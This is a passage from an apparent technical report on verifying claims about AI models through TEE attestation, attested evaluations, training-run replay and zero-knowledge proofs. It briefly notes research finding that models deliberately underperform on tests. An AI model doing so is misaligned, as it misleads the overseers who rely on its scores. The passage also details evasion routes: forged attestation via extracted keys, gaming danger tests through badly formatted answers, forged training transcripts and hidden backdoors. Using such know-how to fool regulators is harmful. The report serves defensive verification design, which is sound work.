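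### Keys, firmware and revocation

Everything above assumes that NVIDIA and the CPU's maker protect their keys. If someone copied an identity key while the factory was writing it to the chip, they could use the copy to sign reports for a device that did not exist. CENSUS found that Intel can derive the private key that certifies each processor's attestation key, so Intel could sign an altered report without breaking the certificate chain. CENSUS considers this unlikely, and a national regulator may be content to rely on Intel's reputation. A government verifying a treaty with the United States would have more reason to worry, because NVIDIA, Intel and AMD are all American companies.

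Firmware flaws are a more ordinary risk. AMD (2026) disclosed one in the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, rated 4.6 out of 10 for severity, that could partly expose confidential data to a privileged user with a malicious hypervisor. The hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines on a host, and the company controls it in the running case. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a flaw that could let an attacker run code on the security processor, which signs AMD's attestation reports. AMD began releasing fixes in December 2025.

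Until an operator installs such a fix, its machines can still produce valid reports about the flawed version. The regulator therefore has to remove old versions from list F and give operators a deadline for updating. Updates can also be hard to reverse, so an operator may want time to test a version before the regulator requires it. For example, NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* notes that the company does not support downgrading H100 and H200 servers from firmware 1.8.0 to 1.7.1 or earlier.

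Revocation is the only way to withdraw trust from a particular chip. In Intel's sample token, the GPU's certificate chain expires on 31 December 9999, while the certificates for the reference values expire in 2027. If a chip's key leaked, its certificate would therefore remain valid until someone noticed the leak and NVIDIA revoked the certificate. A regulator that wants to exclude a chip for its own reasons, such as a suspected diversion, would do better to keep its own list of excluded chips than to depend on NVIDIA's revocations.

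### Physical possession

In 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the attestation guarantees of current Intel and AMD processors, and of the NVIDIA GPUs that depend on them, as SecurityWeek reported.

The manufacturers replied that such attacks lie outside their threat models, the attacks their products are meant to resist. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for mitigations. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains the company's earlier position that these attacks are out of scope. The security writer Bruce Schneier disagrees, arguing in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly what the technology is supposed to protect against.

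The boundary is not entirely consistent either. Gu and colleagues describe a threat model for NVIDIA's GPUs in which an attacker may have physical access to the host and intercept traffic between the CPU and the GPU. NVIDIA encrypts that traffic, but the GPU still depends on a CPU whose maker excludes physical attacks from its own threat model. NVIDIA's threat model also excludes opening the GPU's package, on the grounds that this is highly impractical, so the GPU does not encrypt its own memory while running. That exclusion may be reasonable for a commercial data centre, but a state with a chip laboratory could find opening the package practical.

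The manufacturers' reply is somewhat persuasive for a cloud customer, who relies on the cloud company to guard the building and can switch providers if it stops trusting that company. In the running case, the regulator can't choose a more trustworthy company to inspect. The company under inspection guards its own building, employs the engineers who maintain the machines, and may have a strong reason to cheat.

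While a successful attack on a cloud customer exposes that customer's data, one by the company under inspection could make the regulator's evidence worthless. Intel has acknowledged in a statement that two similar attacks can reach attestation keys. With such a key, a company could sign a report that listed approved software while it ran something else. The regulator would see a valid signature and have no reason to ask for the key to be revoked.

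Claim (a) therefore depends on nobody having tampered with any part of the server, not just on the company leaving its chips unopened. The regulator needs evidence of this from outside the attestation system, such as seals, cameras or inspections. Suppose the company tampered with 25 of its 1,250 servers, affecting 200 GPUs. Inspectors who examined 100 servers at random would miss all 25 about 12% of the time, and examining 200 would reduce that to about 1%. But the company would then have to admit inspectors to the rooms where its confidential workloads run, which it had hoped to avoid by using attestation.

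## From a software hash to a fact about a model

A passed check shows that a server started with known software. Fact (c) is about how a model behaves, which no processor can measure directly. Hashing the weights doesn't help by itself, because a dangerous model and a harmless one both produce hashes that look random. But the hardware can prove that a particular program ran. If that program is a test whose workings the regulator knows, proof that it ran on a given model and produced a given score is evidence about the model.

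Researchers call this *property attestation*. The simple alternative is to send the model to a trusted tester who signs the score. The model-sharing site Hugging Face offers a service of this kind, but the developer has to hand over the model. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, built the first general system that uses a TEE instead. A small program inside the TEE hashes its inputs, does a calculation on them and has the hardware sign the hashes together with the result. For a test, the signed statement has roughly this form:

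Sign(*P*, H(*M*), H(*D*), *R*, *n*)

*P* is the measurement of the test program, *M* the model, *D* the test data, *R* the result and *n* the regulator's nonce. A verifier who has read the program can conclude that *R* is the score of *M* on *D*. As Duddu and colleagues acknowledge, the signature guarantees that the calculation took place but not that it was correct, so the hardware will sign a wrong score if the program has a bug.

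### Fact (c), step by step

The rewritten claim was that the model whose weights hash to *h* scored below 20 on version 3 of test T, under the conditions in file S. The protocol in *Attestable Audits* fits this claim closely. The steps below follow that protocol and add a few precautions a regulator would need.

**The regulator, the company and the owner of the questions agree on a test program** before anyone loads secret data. They can publish the program and still keep the questions private. The way the program scores unreadable answers can change the result. In the experiment that accompanied the protocol, a model got 51.4% of multiple-choice questions right, or 57.4% if the researchers left out answers that their program could not parse. On a test of dangerous knowledge, counting unreadable answers as wrong lowers the score and makes the model look safer, so a company could pass by training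 its model to format answers badly. The program should reject any run with more than a few unreadable answers.

**Reproducible builds.** Reviewers read source code, but the hardware hashes the compiled program. Compilers often insert timestamps and file paths, so two people who compile the same source can get different hashes. A *reproducible build* removes these variations and fixes the version of every tool, so anyone who compiles the source gets the same file, bit for bit. The regulator and the company can each build the program and compare hashes. If the hashes match, that value becomes the reference value for *P*.

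The company commits to a model before the test by publishing the model's hash, *h*. If outsiders might recognise the model from *h*, the company publishes a commitment to the weights instead. Without this step, it could test twenty versions and present the one with the lowest score.

The TEE creates a new key pair, and the hardware signs the public key together with the program's measurement. The company checks this evidence and encrypts its weights so that only this TEE can read them. The owner of the questions does the same with the questions. Neither has to trust the other, but both have to trust the TEE's manufacturer.

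The TEE hashes both uploads and runs the test in a sandbox, a restricted environment that stops malicious code in the test or the model from altering measurements already taken. The test produces a single result.

The TEE signs the verdict "below 20" together with the regulator's nonce and the hashes of the weights, program, questions and file S.

The company could still discard a bad result and try again, so the record goes into a *transparency log*, a public list whose operator can add entries but can't remove them unnoticed. The operator hashes each entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, covers the whole list. To prove that an entry is in a log of a million entries, the operator supplies about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's. The operator could still show different logs to different people,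 so readers need to compare roots.

In *Attestable Audits*, the TEE publishes one record when it creates its keys and another with the result. If the owner of the questions uploads them only after the first record and *h* are both in the log, the company can't hide a run that it abandoned.

### Whose building the test runs in

*Attestable Audits* includes physical attackers in its threat model and relies on memory encryption to stop them. The 2025 attacks on Intel and AMD servers have made that reliance hard to defend for those processors. A company that extracted an attestation key could forge a test result.

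Fact (c) is easier to protect than fact (a), because the test needs one server rather than all 1,250 and the regulator can negotiate where that server stands. At a neutral site, the company could not tamper with the hardware. But its weights would then be at that site, and whoever runs it could use the same kind of attack to steal them. Baker and colleagues say that verification still needs, among other infrastructure, small clusters that both sides can physically secure. This kind of test would be a good use for one.

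Another option is to repeat the test on TEEs from several manufacturers. *Attestable Audits* notes that this lets each party choose which manufacturer's evidence to believe, but that a flaw in any one of the TEEs could expose the weights and the questions.

### What researchers have built

| System | Hardware | Largest model tested | Cost of an attested test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duddu and colleagues | Intel SGX, no GPU | 14.7 million parameters | At most 0.35% more time than the same TEE without attestation |
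| *Attestable Audits* | Amazon Nitro Enclaves, no GPU | 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each | 2.2 times the price of an ordinary CPU |

Those two overheads have different baselines. Duddu and colleagues measured only what attestation adds to a workload already inside a TEE, while the second figure includes the overhead of the TEE itself.

The Amazon prototype was slow mostly because it ran without a GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on a GPU, so a test that generated 100,000 tokens would take 15 hours instead of eight minutes. At the paper's prices of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens for the enclave and $0.12 for the GPU, the enclave costs about 48 times as much. The paper's introduction gives a figure of 21.7 times, but that ratio matches the paper's price for an ordinary CPU.

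Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, moved property attestation to an Intel TDX virtual machine with an H100. They tested language models of up to 8 billion parameters. They also dealt with data sets too large for protected memory. Such data stay on disk, where a dishonest operator could change a record after the program has hashed it, so their program hashes each record at the moment it reads it. Training software reads records in random order, which would make an ordinary running hash come out differently each time. They multiply the hashes of the records instead. If the program reads each record once, the result is

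MSH(*D*) = ∏ H(*dᵢ* ‖ *i*) mod *q*

where *dᵢ* is record number *i* and *q* is a large prime. The product is the same in any order, and including *i* exposes an operator who supplies one record in place of another.

This takes about 2.3 milliseconds per record. On MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test, attestation took 8% to 11% of the running time when the questions were on disk, and 0.9% to 2.5% when they were in protected memory. Chantasantitam and colleagues also used a formal verification tool to check their protocol against an attacker who controls the host and the network. They assume that the model fits in one GPU's memory and leave training across several machines to future work.

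Hashing the weights takes longer. It took about 27 seconds for a 15 GB model. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take half an hour, which is acceptable once per test but not for every answer.

The Amazon prototype also shows why the regulator should insist on testing the exact weights that the company deploys. The protocol lets a TEE certify that a compressed model came from a particular original, so that a test of the compressed model can stand in for a test of the original. But the compressed model scored 51.4% on the multiple-choice test, while the uncompressed one scored 58.9%, though with a different context size. The substitution is unsuitable in a test for danger, because a model that scores 22 could pass a test with a maximum of 20 if its compressed version scores 19.

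### From prototypes to pilots

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small pilot of the approach that OpenMined, a non-profit, ran with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Anthropic provided an open-source model in place of its own, and the institute hosted the test dataset, CAMEL-bio. The test ran in an H100 enclave with OpenMined's PySyft software. The pilot addressed whether the method was practical, but no company had to risk secret weights.

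*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) cites OpenMined's work with Anthropic, the institute and others as evidence that routine outside scrutiny is feasible. That was optimistic at the time, because the evidence included a pilot on a public model. A later announcement, OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, is stronger evidence. Google, the evaluation institute AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute took part. The Singapore institute and the benchmark consortium MLCommons supplied unpublished prompts, so both sides had something to protect. The claim that this evaluation was the first comes from OpenMined, which makes PySyft. NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners, and intends to use the results to inform voluntary standards.

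### A small complete example: grant applications

The same method can settle a dispute between a funding agency and an applicant. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) considers an agency that uses a language model to help score proposals. The agency has to keep the scoring rubric secret, or applicants would tailor their proposals to the model. But a rejected applicant may suspect that the agency used a different rubric or changed the score.

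The design works as follows:

1. When the agency adopts its policy, it signs a manifest of the approved hashes for the model, rubric, prompt template and software, and puts it in a transparency log.
2. When a proposal arrives, the agency hashes the original file. It then strips out hidden text, which might contain instructions to the model, records anything suspicious and hashes the cleaned version.
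3. A TEE starts, and an independent verifier compares its measurement with the manifest.
4. The model scores the cleaned text. The TEE signs a bundle containing the evaluation, the time, the measurement and the hashes of both versions of the proposal.
5. The bundle goes into an append-only log and to a panel of people, who make the decision.

If the applicant appeals, an auditor can check that the agency evaluated the file she sent, that it used the approved rubric and that nobody edited the scores. The cleaning takes place outside the TEE, so the auditor also has to repeat it on the original file and see whether the hash matches.

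Bicakci acknowledges that a biased model or a bad rubric would pass every one of these checks. The paper presents a design and reports no measurements of speed or cost. Bicakci also notes that an agency that keeps its own manifest has a conflict of interest, so an independent body would be a better custodian. In the running case, someone other than the company should likewise keep the list of approved test programs, and it should be entered in the log before the test begins.

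### Binding the result to the deployed model

The signed result applies only to the weights with hash *h*, and customers may be using other weights. *Beyond Training* lists lying about which model is deployed as one of the threats a deployer poses.

*Attestable Audits* addresses this with a second TEE that serves the model. Before accepting any prompts, this TEE fetches the test record from the log, hashes the weights that the company loads, and stops if the hash doesn't match the one in the record. It then signs each answer together with the prompt, the model's hash and the test result. A customer can check that the answer came from the tested model. If the answer is harmful, the customer can later give a regulator proof that a model with a passing score produced it.

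Attesting every answer separately would waste time. In the system of Chantasantitam and colleagues, a single attested answer from an 8-billion-parameter model took 43 seconds instead of 15, mostly because the program hashed the weights again. Over a conversation of 50 prompts, attestation raised the total time only from 227 to 256 seconds. Duddu and colleagues suggest reducing the time further by having the TEE create an ordinary signing key when it starts, get the hardware to attest to that key once, and then sign answers with it. For their smallest model, this cut the extra time per answer from 29.7 milliseconds to 0.9.

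The company could change how the model behaves without altering its original weights. It could attach an *adapter*, a small set of additional weights, or remove a system prompt, the standing instructions that had made the model refuse certain questions during the test. The serving program therefore has to hash adapters, system prompts and tool settings as well as the weights, and compare them with file S.

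Updates are a more routine problem, because fine-tuned weights have no test result of their own. A chain of attestations can prove that the new model was made by training the old one on particular data, but it can't prove that the new model would still score below 20. The company has to rerun the test, and the regulator should expect it to do so at every update.

Even then, the binding covers only the servers that take part. The company could serve the tested model from 1,000 attested servers and run a different one on the other 250. A regulator could pose as a customer and look for answers that lack a valid signature, but this would not detect a model that the company uses only internally.

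### What can leak through the result

The test program reads every weight, so a malicious one could try to leak the weights through its output. A pass-or-fail verdict prevents this because it carries only one bit, and even a whole-number score from 0 to 100 carries less than seven bits. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter holds 128 billion bits, which is too many to copy through a series of verdicts.

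One well-chosen bit can still be valuable. Suppose the secret test set contained passages from a publisher's archive instead of questions about biology. A high score would suggest that the company had trained its model on the archive. Since the company can't inspect the test set itself, it needs a reviewer that both sides trust to inspect it, and a limit on how many test sets anyone may run. That limit is easy to enforce because the log contains the hash of each test set.

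A program can also disclose information through its running time or its error messages. If it crashes on some models and not on others, a crash reveals something about the model that the parties did not agree to disclose. The parties could fix the running time in advance and allow only one generic error message.

The questions need protection from the company too. The test should run without a network connection and in a fresh TEE with no permanent storage, so that the model can't transmit or store the questions. If the company owns the server, it may still learn something from the timing of the computation. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude such side channels from their threat model.

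Hiding everything except the verdict also prevents the regulator from reading the model's answers. Models can deliberately underperform in tests, as research cited in *Attestable Audits* has found, and a person reading the answers might notice something odd. As a compromise, the TEE could encrypt the answers under a key split between the company and the regulator, so that the two could decrypt them together in a dispute.

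### Reading the code behind the hash

A reproducible build connects the hash to the source code, but somebody still has to read that code. The Trusted Computing Group considers it impossible to audit every piece of software. It recommends a single thorough audit that many customers can share, or publishing the software so that anyone can inspect it, with a transparency log to prevent later tampering. The log stops an operator from running a malicious version and hiding it afterwards, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone has inspected the software. The group adds that unexplained hashes are of no real use against a state that forces a cloud provider to install a compromised version.

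The quantity of code makes this hard. In the system that Duddu and colleagues built, the measurement covers the short script that runs the test, PyTorch (a very large machine-learning library), and every other file that the TEE uses. Two reviewers could check the script properly, but they are unlikely to read all of PyTorch for one test, so they will have to rely on the people who use and maintain it. An update to any of these files also changes the hash, and somebody has to approve the new version.

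Duddu and colleagues propose that an endorser issue a certificate stating which property a program with a given hash may attest to. In the running example, the regulator could require two such certificates, one from its own reviewer and one from the company's. If a reviewer later found a flaw in the test program, the log would list every result the flawed version had produced, so the regulator would know which models to retest.

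## Proving how a model was trained by replaying parts of the run

An attested test shows how a model behaves but not how the company made it. Fact (d) is the company's claim that a declared training run, on declared data, produced the weights it now uses. The regulator could check this by replaying parts of the run, which takes less computation than repeating all of it. Training is a long series of small steps, and each step depends only on the state left by the previous step, the next batch of data and the settings. Anyone who has these can recompute a stretch from the middle of the run without recomputing what came before it.

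### The procedure

A replay check works as follows:

1. The company saves the weights every *k* steps, along with the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each weight. Developers already save such *checkpoints* so that they can restart a run after a failure.
2. The company hashes the checkpoints, the settings and the batches of data in the order it used them. It combines the hashes into one commitment to the training transcript.
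3. Once the regulator has the commitment, it picks segments at random. A segment is the stretch of training between two neighbouring checkpoints.
4. For each segment, the verifier obtains the starting checkpoint and the data and confirms that they match the committed hashes. It then repeats the *k* steps and compares its result with the company's next checkpoint.

If *W* is the company's checkpoint and *Ŵ* is the recomputed one, the verifier accepts the segment when

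‖*Ŵ* − *W*‖ ≤ δ

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights, usually the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The tolerance δ must be above zero on ordinary hardware because two honest computations of the same steps rarely give exactly the same weights.

### Why honest replays differ

Computers round the results of almost every operation, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps four significant digits and has to add 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1,000 + 0.4, it rounds 1,000.4 to 1,000, and adding the other 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001.

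A GPU divides a long sum among thousands of parallel units. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh explain in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) that different GPU models divide the work differently, and varying memory access delays also change the order of the additions. Two machines can therefore produce different weights from the same code, data and random seed.

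In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) measured how quickly these differences grow. They trained two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, for 78,000 steps each. They expressed the error in each replay as a fraction of the distance between two models trained independently from different starting weights. When they repeated the whole ResNet-20 run with the same starting weights and batches, the error was 0.955, so the copy was almost as far from the original as an independently trained one. When they replayed one step at a time, the largest error was about 0.001.

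Replaying short segments from saved checkpoints prevents the errors from accumulating. The tolerance must be larger than the error in an honest replay but well below the distance between unrelated models. Jia and colleagues found that a tolerance could meet both conditions even with only one checkpoint per pass through the data, which was already common practice and so required no extra storage. They also tried PyTorch's settings meant to make training repeatable. These reduced the whole-run error for ResNet-20 to 0.569 but slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. The settings did not reduce the error for ResNet-50.

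### From ownership disputes to regulation

Jia and colleagues designed their scheme mainly for disputes over stolen models. The firm that trained a model can produce the intermediate checkpoints, while a thief has only the final weights. Their verifier first tests whether the starting weights look random. This catches a thief who claims that the stolen weights were the random starting weights, because even brief training is detectable. On average, ResNet-20 failed the test after seven training steps and ResNet-50 after one. If the run started from an existing model, the owner has to supply a transcript for that model too. The verifier then replays the segments with the largest changes in weights, on the theory that a forger would need some implausibly large jumps.

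The scheme assumes a forger who wants to spend less than the original training cost. A regulated company, by contrast, has already trained the model, knows the true transcript and may be willing to pay a lot to hide part of it.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) addresses this second kind of adversary in a plan for enforcing rules on large training runs. At random moments, the firmware on each AI chip would briefly freeze the chip and record a hash of the weights in its memory. Inspectors would later read the hashes from randomly chosen chips, and the owner would have to supply a transcript that accounted for each hash. The owner could not hide a run just by leaving it out of its declaration, because the chips would have recorded traces of it.

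Shavit also calculated how many chips the inspectors would need to examine. If a secret run occupies *m* of a company's *C* chips for a year, the number of inspections needed for a probability *p* of catching it is

*s* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − (*m*/*C*)(1 − e^(−*fT*)))

where *f* is the average number of snapshots per chip per day and *T* is the number of days between rounds of inspection. Shavit uses one snapshot every ten days and monthly inspections. A year-long run of 10²⁵ operations would need about 317 H100s at their full rated speed. For the company in the running case, with 10,000 chips, about 75 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching it. A run the size of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020 that took 3 × 10²³ operations, would need only ten chips, and inspectors would have to examine about 2,400 a year. If the rule is a limit on compute, these figures apply to the part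 of the run above the limit, because snapshots taken earlier are not evidence of a violation.

The plan had not been tested in experiments, and Shavit pointed out several gaps. The firmware would have to know which part of the chip's memory held the weights. Data centres also use AI chips for other work, such as climate modelling. Shavit knew of no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish this from AI work, so some chips would have to be exempt. No one had a proven method for checking a transcript when the prover was willing to spend more than the original run cost.

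Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, began to address that last problem and tested their checks on language models. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on about 8.8 billion tokens, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and also used public checkpoints from three Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters.

Their main discovery was that a model briefly memorises what it has just read. They measured this for a piece of text *d* and weights *W* by comparing the model's loss, or prediction error, on *d* with its average loss on text it had never seen:

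*M*(*d*, *W*) = (average loss on unseen text) − (loss on *d*)

On average, this value peaked at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on *d* and then declined. A verifier can therefore test whether a checkpoint came from training on the declared data by running the model on a small sample of that data, without retraining. With 1% of the data, the new checks used 1.3% of the original training compute. The verifier can then reserve full replays for suspicious segments.

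Choi and colleagues tried four ways of cheating on GPT-2:

- **Joining two runs.** They reported the beginning of one run and the end of another. The weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memory of the earlier data.
- **Inventing checkpoints.** They smoothed over the jump by averaging the weights on either side. The invented checkpoints failed the memorisation test.
- **Leaving out declared data.** They skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the data in a segment, and the memorisation test distinguished each case from honest training.
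- **Adding undeclared data.** The memorisation test missed this, because the verifier can't test for text that it doesn't have. A full replay detected it even when the addition was only 5% of one segment.

### Committing to the data in advance

Other researchers constructed false transcripts that passed the checks in early replay schemes. One technique was to choose the data based on the current weights. A forger who knows those weights can construct or reorder examples so that the next training step moves them in a chosen direction, and can use this to steer a fake run towards the real model.

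Choi and colleagues prevent this by making the order of the data depend on the data themselves. The company hashes every item and combines the hashes into a seed:

*s* = H(H(*d*₁) ‖ H(*d*₂) ‖ … ‖ H(*dₐ*) ‖ *r*)

The number *r* lets the company repeat an experiment with the same data and a different seed. A public algorithm then uses *s* to generate the starting weights and the order of the data. If the company changes one character in one document, it gets a different seed and a completely different order. So it can't adjust individual examples during the run, and it can't substitute a similar data set afterwards, because the checkpoints would not match the new order.

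The regulator also needs evidence that the company made the commitment before the run. Shavit suggests that the chip's firmware record the commitment before the snapshots. An entry in a transparency log would serve the same purpose without new firmware.

This defence leaves several gaps. The order covers only the data the company declared, so the company can still mix in other data. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their checks would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments, so the checks can't detect copyright violations or a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The checks would also miss small direct edits to the weights. A company might be able to disguise a large change by training at a lower learning rate than it reported. The commitment also doesn't show whether the declared data are acceptable, so the verifier has to check that separately.

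In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts at a task, so most of the data do not exist when the run begins. The company can commit to each new batch before training on it, but only if the batches are large and the company doesn't generate them with the changing model.

### Making the replay exact

If the company and the verifier could get identical results, the tolerance could be zero. They would only need to compare hashes, and even one undeclared document would normally make the replay fail. Much of the work since 2023 has tried to make the results identical.

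Srivastava and colleagues had the company and the verifier both calculate with 64-bit numbers and round the results to 32 bits, which removes most of the differences between their results. Sometimes the two results lie on either side of a rounding boundary, so one machine rounds up and the other down. The company therefore records which way it rounded when a result is near a boundary, and the verifier copies its choices. The method reproduced training of ResNet-50 and fine-tuning of GPT-2 exactly across three types of NVIDIA GPU. But developers now train large models mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so 64-bit arithmetic would make training much slower.

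*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) instead makes every machine perform its operations in the same order. Its software library, RepOps, added about 60% to the running time of a Llama model with around a billion parameters on an A100 GPU. The paper also describes a procedure for settling disputes when two parties run the same training and get different results. The parties compare hashes of their checkpoints to find the first training step where they differ, then compare hashes within that step to find the first operation that differs. A referee recomputes only that operation. In the running case, a company that disputed a failed replay could ask for this procedure, and the referee would not need a large computer.

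Gensyn, the company behind RepOps, has since used it for a complete training run. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100s for about a month. They published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. The order of the data doesn't depend on the number of machines, and the GPUs combine their results in a fixed order. A single machine can therefore do the work of all 48 GPUs in sequence and get the same bits, even on an ordinary processor or an Apple computer.

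Anyone can check a step, but checking them all would take a long time. A typical step took 28 seconds on 48 GPUs, so a single H100 would need about 22 minutes to replay one step and more than three and a half years to replay the whole run. Gensyn proposes dividing the work among many volunteers. The final hash only commits the trainer to a claim about how the model was trained. Proving that claim depends on people replaying the steps, although the report states that the hash itself is definitive proof.

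Exactness slowed training. On the full cluster, the same model trained 5.2 times faster with ordinary PyTorch, or 6.7 times faster when the exact version also hashed the model's state at every step, as Gensyn did in the published run. To limit the slowdown, Donaghy and colleagues used 8-bit arithmetic for much of the model, and its loss ended up about 0.2 higher than that of a 16-bit version. With a 5.2-fold slowdown, the 10,000 chips of the company in the running case would train only as fast as about 1,900 normally would. That may be tolerable for a small public model, but a company competing to build the largest models is unlikely to accept it.

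Replaying reinforcement learning also requires reproducing the answers the model generated during training. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, reported in September 2025 that answers varied mainly because servers process different numbers of requests together, which changes the order in which numbers are added. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), later work with a project called slime made reinforcement learning fully reproducible. With such a system, a company could commit to its prompts, code and random seeds in advance, and the verifier could regenerate the answers during a replay. This might close the gap in the data-order defence, but none of the work described here has tested it against a forger.

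### How many segments to check

If a fraction *f* of the segments are false and the verifier replays *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

The table gives the results for 300 replays.

| False segments | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% |

If a fraction *f* of the segments contain a violation, the verifier needs about 3/*f* replays for a 95% chance of catching one. This explains why Baker and colleagues expect a rule about 90% of a model's training data to be easier to verify than a rule about all of it. If undeclared data filled a tenth of the segments, 44 replays would have a 99% chance of finding some of it. But if the company hid all of it in one segment out of 10,000, the verifier would have to replay 9,500 different segments, nearly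 the whole run, for a 95% chance of finding it.

These figures assume that a replay always exposes a false segment. If the tolerance is loose enough for half of the false segments to pass, the chance in the second row falls from 95% to 78%.

Shorter segments reduce the computation needed for each replay but require more storage. Replaying 300 segments repeats 3% of the training if the run has 10,000 segments and 30% if it has 1,000. For a model with 100 billion parameters, a checkpoint with 32-bit weights and the usual two running averages per weight takes up 1.2 terabytes, so 10,000 of them would fill 12 petabytes. The company could save fewer checkpoints and recreate the missing ones when the regulator asks. Arun and colleagues calculate that with 20 saved checkpoints at each level of detail, narrowing a dispute down to one step would require repeating less than 6% of the run. This works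 well when replay is exact, but on ordinary hardware the recreated checkpoints would differ slightly from the originals, and the verifier would have to allow for the difference.

The company also knows which segments would be most useful to falsify. For example, it could train honestly, fine-tune the model on prohibited data at the very end, and report the fine-tuning as part of the last segment. A random sample of 300 would miss that segment 97% of the time. The regulator should therefore always replay the first and last segments, and any in which the weights changed unusually fast. The memorisation test takes so little compute that the regulator can run it on all of them.

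### Where to replay a secret run

A replay needs the weights, the data and the training code, which the company wants to keep secret. The experiments so far have avoided this problem. Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier can see everything and will keep it confidential, while Gensyn published everything.

Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a set of chips that the company and the regulator both trust and that is disconnected from the outside world. The company first gives the regulator only hashes of the transcript. When the regulator chooses a segment, the company brings the data and weights to the cluster, which confirms that they match the hashes, replays the segment and reports only whether it passed. The cluster can also run other checks on the data, such as searching for prohibited biological sequences.

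The other option is to replay the segment inside a TEE, which signs the verdict and the hashes. If the segment fits into one protected group of 8 or 72 GPUs, the verifier would not need to link evidence from several groups. As with the attested test, the risk of physical attacks is a reason to put the TEE at a neutral site.

How much data must enter the site depends on how often the model reads each item during training. If a language model reads each document once, a verifier who replays 3% of the run exposes 3% of the data to the site. Replaying the same share exposes more if the model reads the data many times. By a formula in Jia and colleagues, replaying a random 1% of each of 200 passes would require about 87% of the data.

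The replay program needs careful inspection too, because the company wrote most of it. Dishonest code could contain hidden training data or output the expected answer without doing the training. One precaution is to keep the company's next checkpoint out of the machine until the replay has finished. Detecting code and data designed to fool a partial replay is still an unsolved research problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

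### Applying this to fact (d)

The rewritten claim has two parts. The first is that the run with transcript commitment *r* produced the weights with hash *h* from the data with commitment *D*. To support it, the company would log *D*, its code and its settings before training. After training, it would log *r*, and the last checkpoint in the transcript would have to hash to *h*. If the company started from an existing model, the regulator would also need a transcript for that model, unless it was public and had a known hash.

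Suppose the run took 10²⁵ operations and had 10,000 segments. Replaying 300 of them would take 3 × 10²³ operations, about as many as training GPT-3. At the rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second used earlier, a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s would finish in about nine days, and a cluster of 100 would take about three months. Shavit expects governments to find it much easier to persuade developers to accept an overhead of 1% than one of 20%, and the overhead here would be 3%. The replays would have at least a 95% chance of catching a company that had falsified 1% or more of the segments by more than the tolerance. Even if every replay passed, the regulator could not rule out a backdoor, because the company might need only a few documents to insert one.

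The second part of the claim is that the listed chips carried out no other large training run. Replaying the declared run can't show this, because a run of 10²⁵ operations uses only about a third of what 10,000 chips can do in three months. Baker and colleagues suggest also replaying samples of the other declared work, alongside the power readings described earlier. Shavit's snapshots would provide similar evidence from the chips themselves, but the company would have to keep transcripts of even small training runs, because a fragment of weights from a small run looks the same as one from a large run.

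## Zero-knowledge proofs about training and inference

A verifier who replays part of a training run has to bring the weights and data into a machine that both sides trust. With a zero-knowledge proof, the company keeps the weights and data on its own premises, computes the proof there and sends it to the verifier to check.

The obstacle has been the amount of computation needed to produce the file. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) still described such proofs as infeasible for large models. In November, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves answers from a model with 400 billion parameters. Proofs of training still require far more computation, so the method now suits fact (c) much better than fact (d).

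### Turning a network into equations

Proof systems calculate in a *finite field*. They use only the whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1, where *p* is a prime, and keep the remainder after dividing each result by *p*. A neural network uses fractions, so the company first has to convert these to whole numbers.

Consider a layer with two inputs, one output and a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

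*y* = ReLU(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂)

Suppose the secret weights are 0.52 and −0.31, the public inputs are 0.4 and 0.2, and *p* is 97. The exact output is 0.146. The company proceeds as follows:

1. **Round.** It multiplies every number by 10 and rounds. The weights become 5 and −3, and the inputs become 4 and 2. In this field −3 is written as 94, because 94 + 3 = 97.
2. **Commit.** It publishes a commitment to the weights 5 and 94.
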